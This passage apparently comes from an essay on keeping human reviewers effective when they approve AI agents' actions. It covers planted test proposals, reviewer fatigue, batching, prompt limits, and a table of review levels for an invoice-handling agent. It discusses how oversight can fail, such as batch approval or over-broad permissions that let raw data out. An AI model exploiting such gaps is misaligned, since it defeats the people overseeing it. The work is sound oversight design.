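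The researchers believe students got better at telling targets from other shapes, because false alarms didn't increase. But students may instead have become more willing to say "yes". If they started with false alarms on 1% of images, as in the first experiment, becoming willing enough to explain the gain would have raised that rate only to about 1.8%, an increase a small study could easily miss.

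Airports use the method every day, with software that projects pictures of guns, knives or bombs onto X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise almost never get. In the system Becker and colleagues describe, screeners learn at once that a threat they spotted was a projection, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

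Planting harmful proposals takes up reviewers' time. If a company planted them as often as the researchers did when they scattered the images, it would add 200 to every 1,000 real proposals. If each came with a consequence statement, which took people about 33 seconds to judge, reviewing them would add almost two hours of work. A company could plant far fewer and still measure reviewers' performance, but reviewers might not come to see harm as more common.

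Becker and colleagues also suggest using planted cases to notice when someone needs a break, but results from only a few cases can mislead. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of planted cases would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time by chance, so a manager who ordered a break whenever that happened would interrupt many people who were still alert.

### Batches, shifts and limits

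Showing similar requests together may make an odd one easier to notice. Among ten emails to auditors, for example, a file of raw rows could stand out by its size. But a button that approves all ten would let reviewers work like the Cigna doctors who signed refusals in batches without opening the files.

Becker and colleagues mention an experiment that suggests a better use for batches. When researchers asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether the target was there, they missed rare targets no more often than common ones. A reviewer could pick the most suspicious of ten requests and examine it closely. This wouldn't solve the whole problem, because people again missed rare targets more often when they then had to say whether the item they had picked was a target.

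Rotating reviewers lets each of them rest, but a short rest may not be enough. In the brain-scan study of security warnings, people's attention recovered only partly overnight. A new reviewer also doesn't know what the agent has done so far. Handing over between tasks rather than mid-task would lose less of that knowledge.

A limit on prompts per hour protects people only if any prompts over the limit are handled safely. Chemical plants set such limits for alarms, and engineers have to redesign a system that exceeds them. A company with too many approval prompts could remove those for harmless actions, add reviewers or slow the agents down. The limit would have no effect if the company kept every prompt and told reviewers to keep up.

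### Sorting one agent's work

These methods fit together because they suit different actions. An agent that handles a company's invoices might follow these rules:

| Proposed action | What happens | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | It runs without review | Nothing, unless they open the trace |
| Fix a formula in the project folder | It runs, because the user can reverse it | The change, afterwards |
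| Send this month's totals to the auditor | It runs under a permission that the user gave last month | A line in the record |
| Send report.csv to the auditor | It waits, because the file may contain individual rows | The decision summary |
| Delete last year's invoices | It waits for the person responsible for them | What would disappear, and a box in which to type the folder's name |
| Publish the invoices online | The software refuses | A notice that explains how to do it by hand |

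The two emails to the auditor are difficult to tell apart. Both files come from raw invoice rows, so a permission for "files made from invoices" would also cover report.csv. The permission has to require either a recorded step that adds up the rows or a check of the file itself. If the software can do neither, both emails should wait for a person. That would give the company only one more prompt a month, and it would keep the raw rows from being sent under an old permission.
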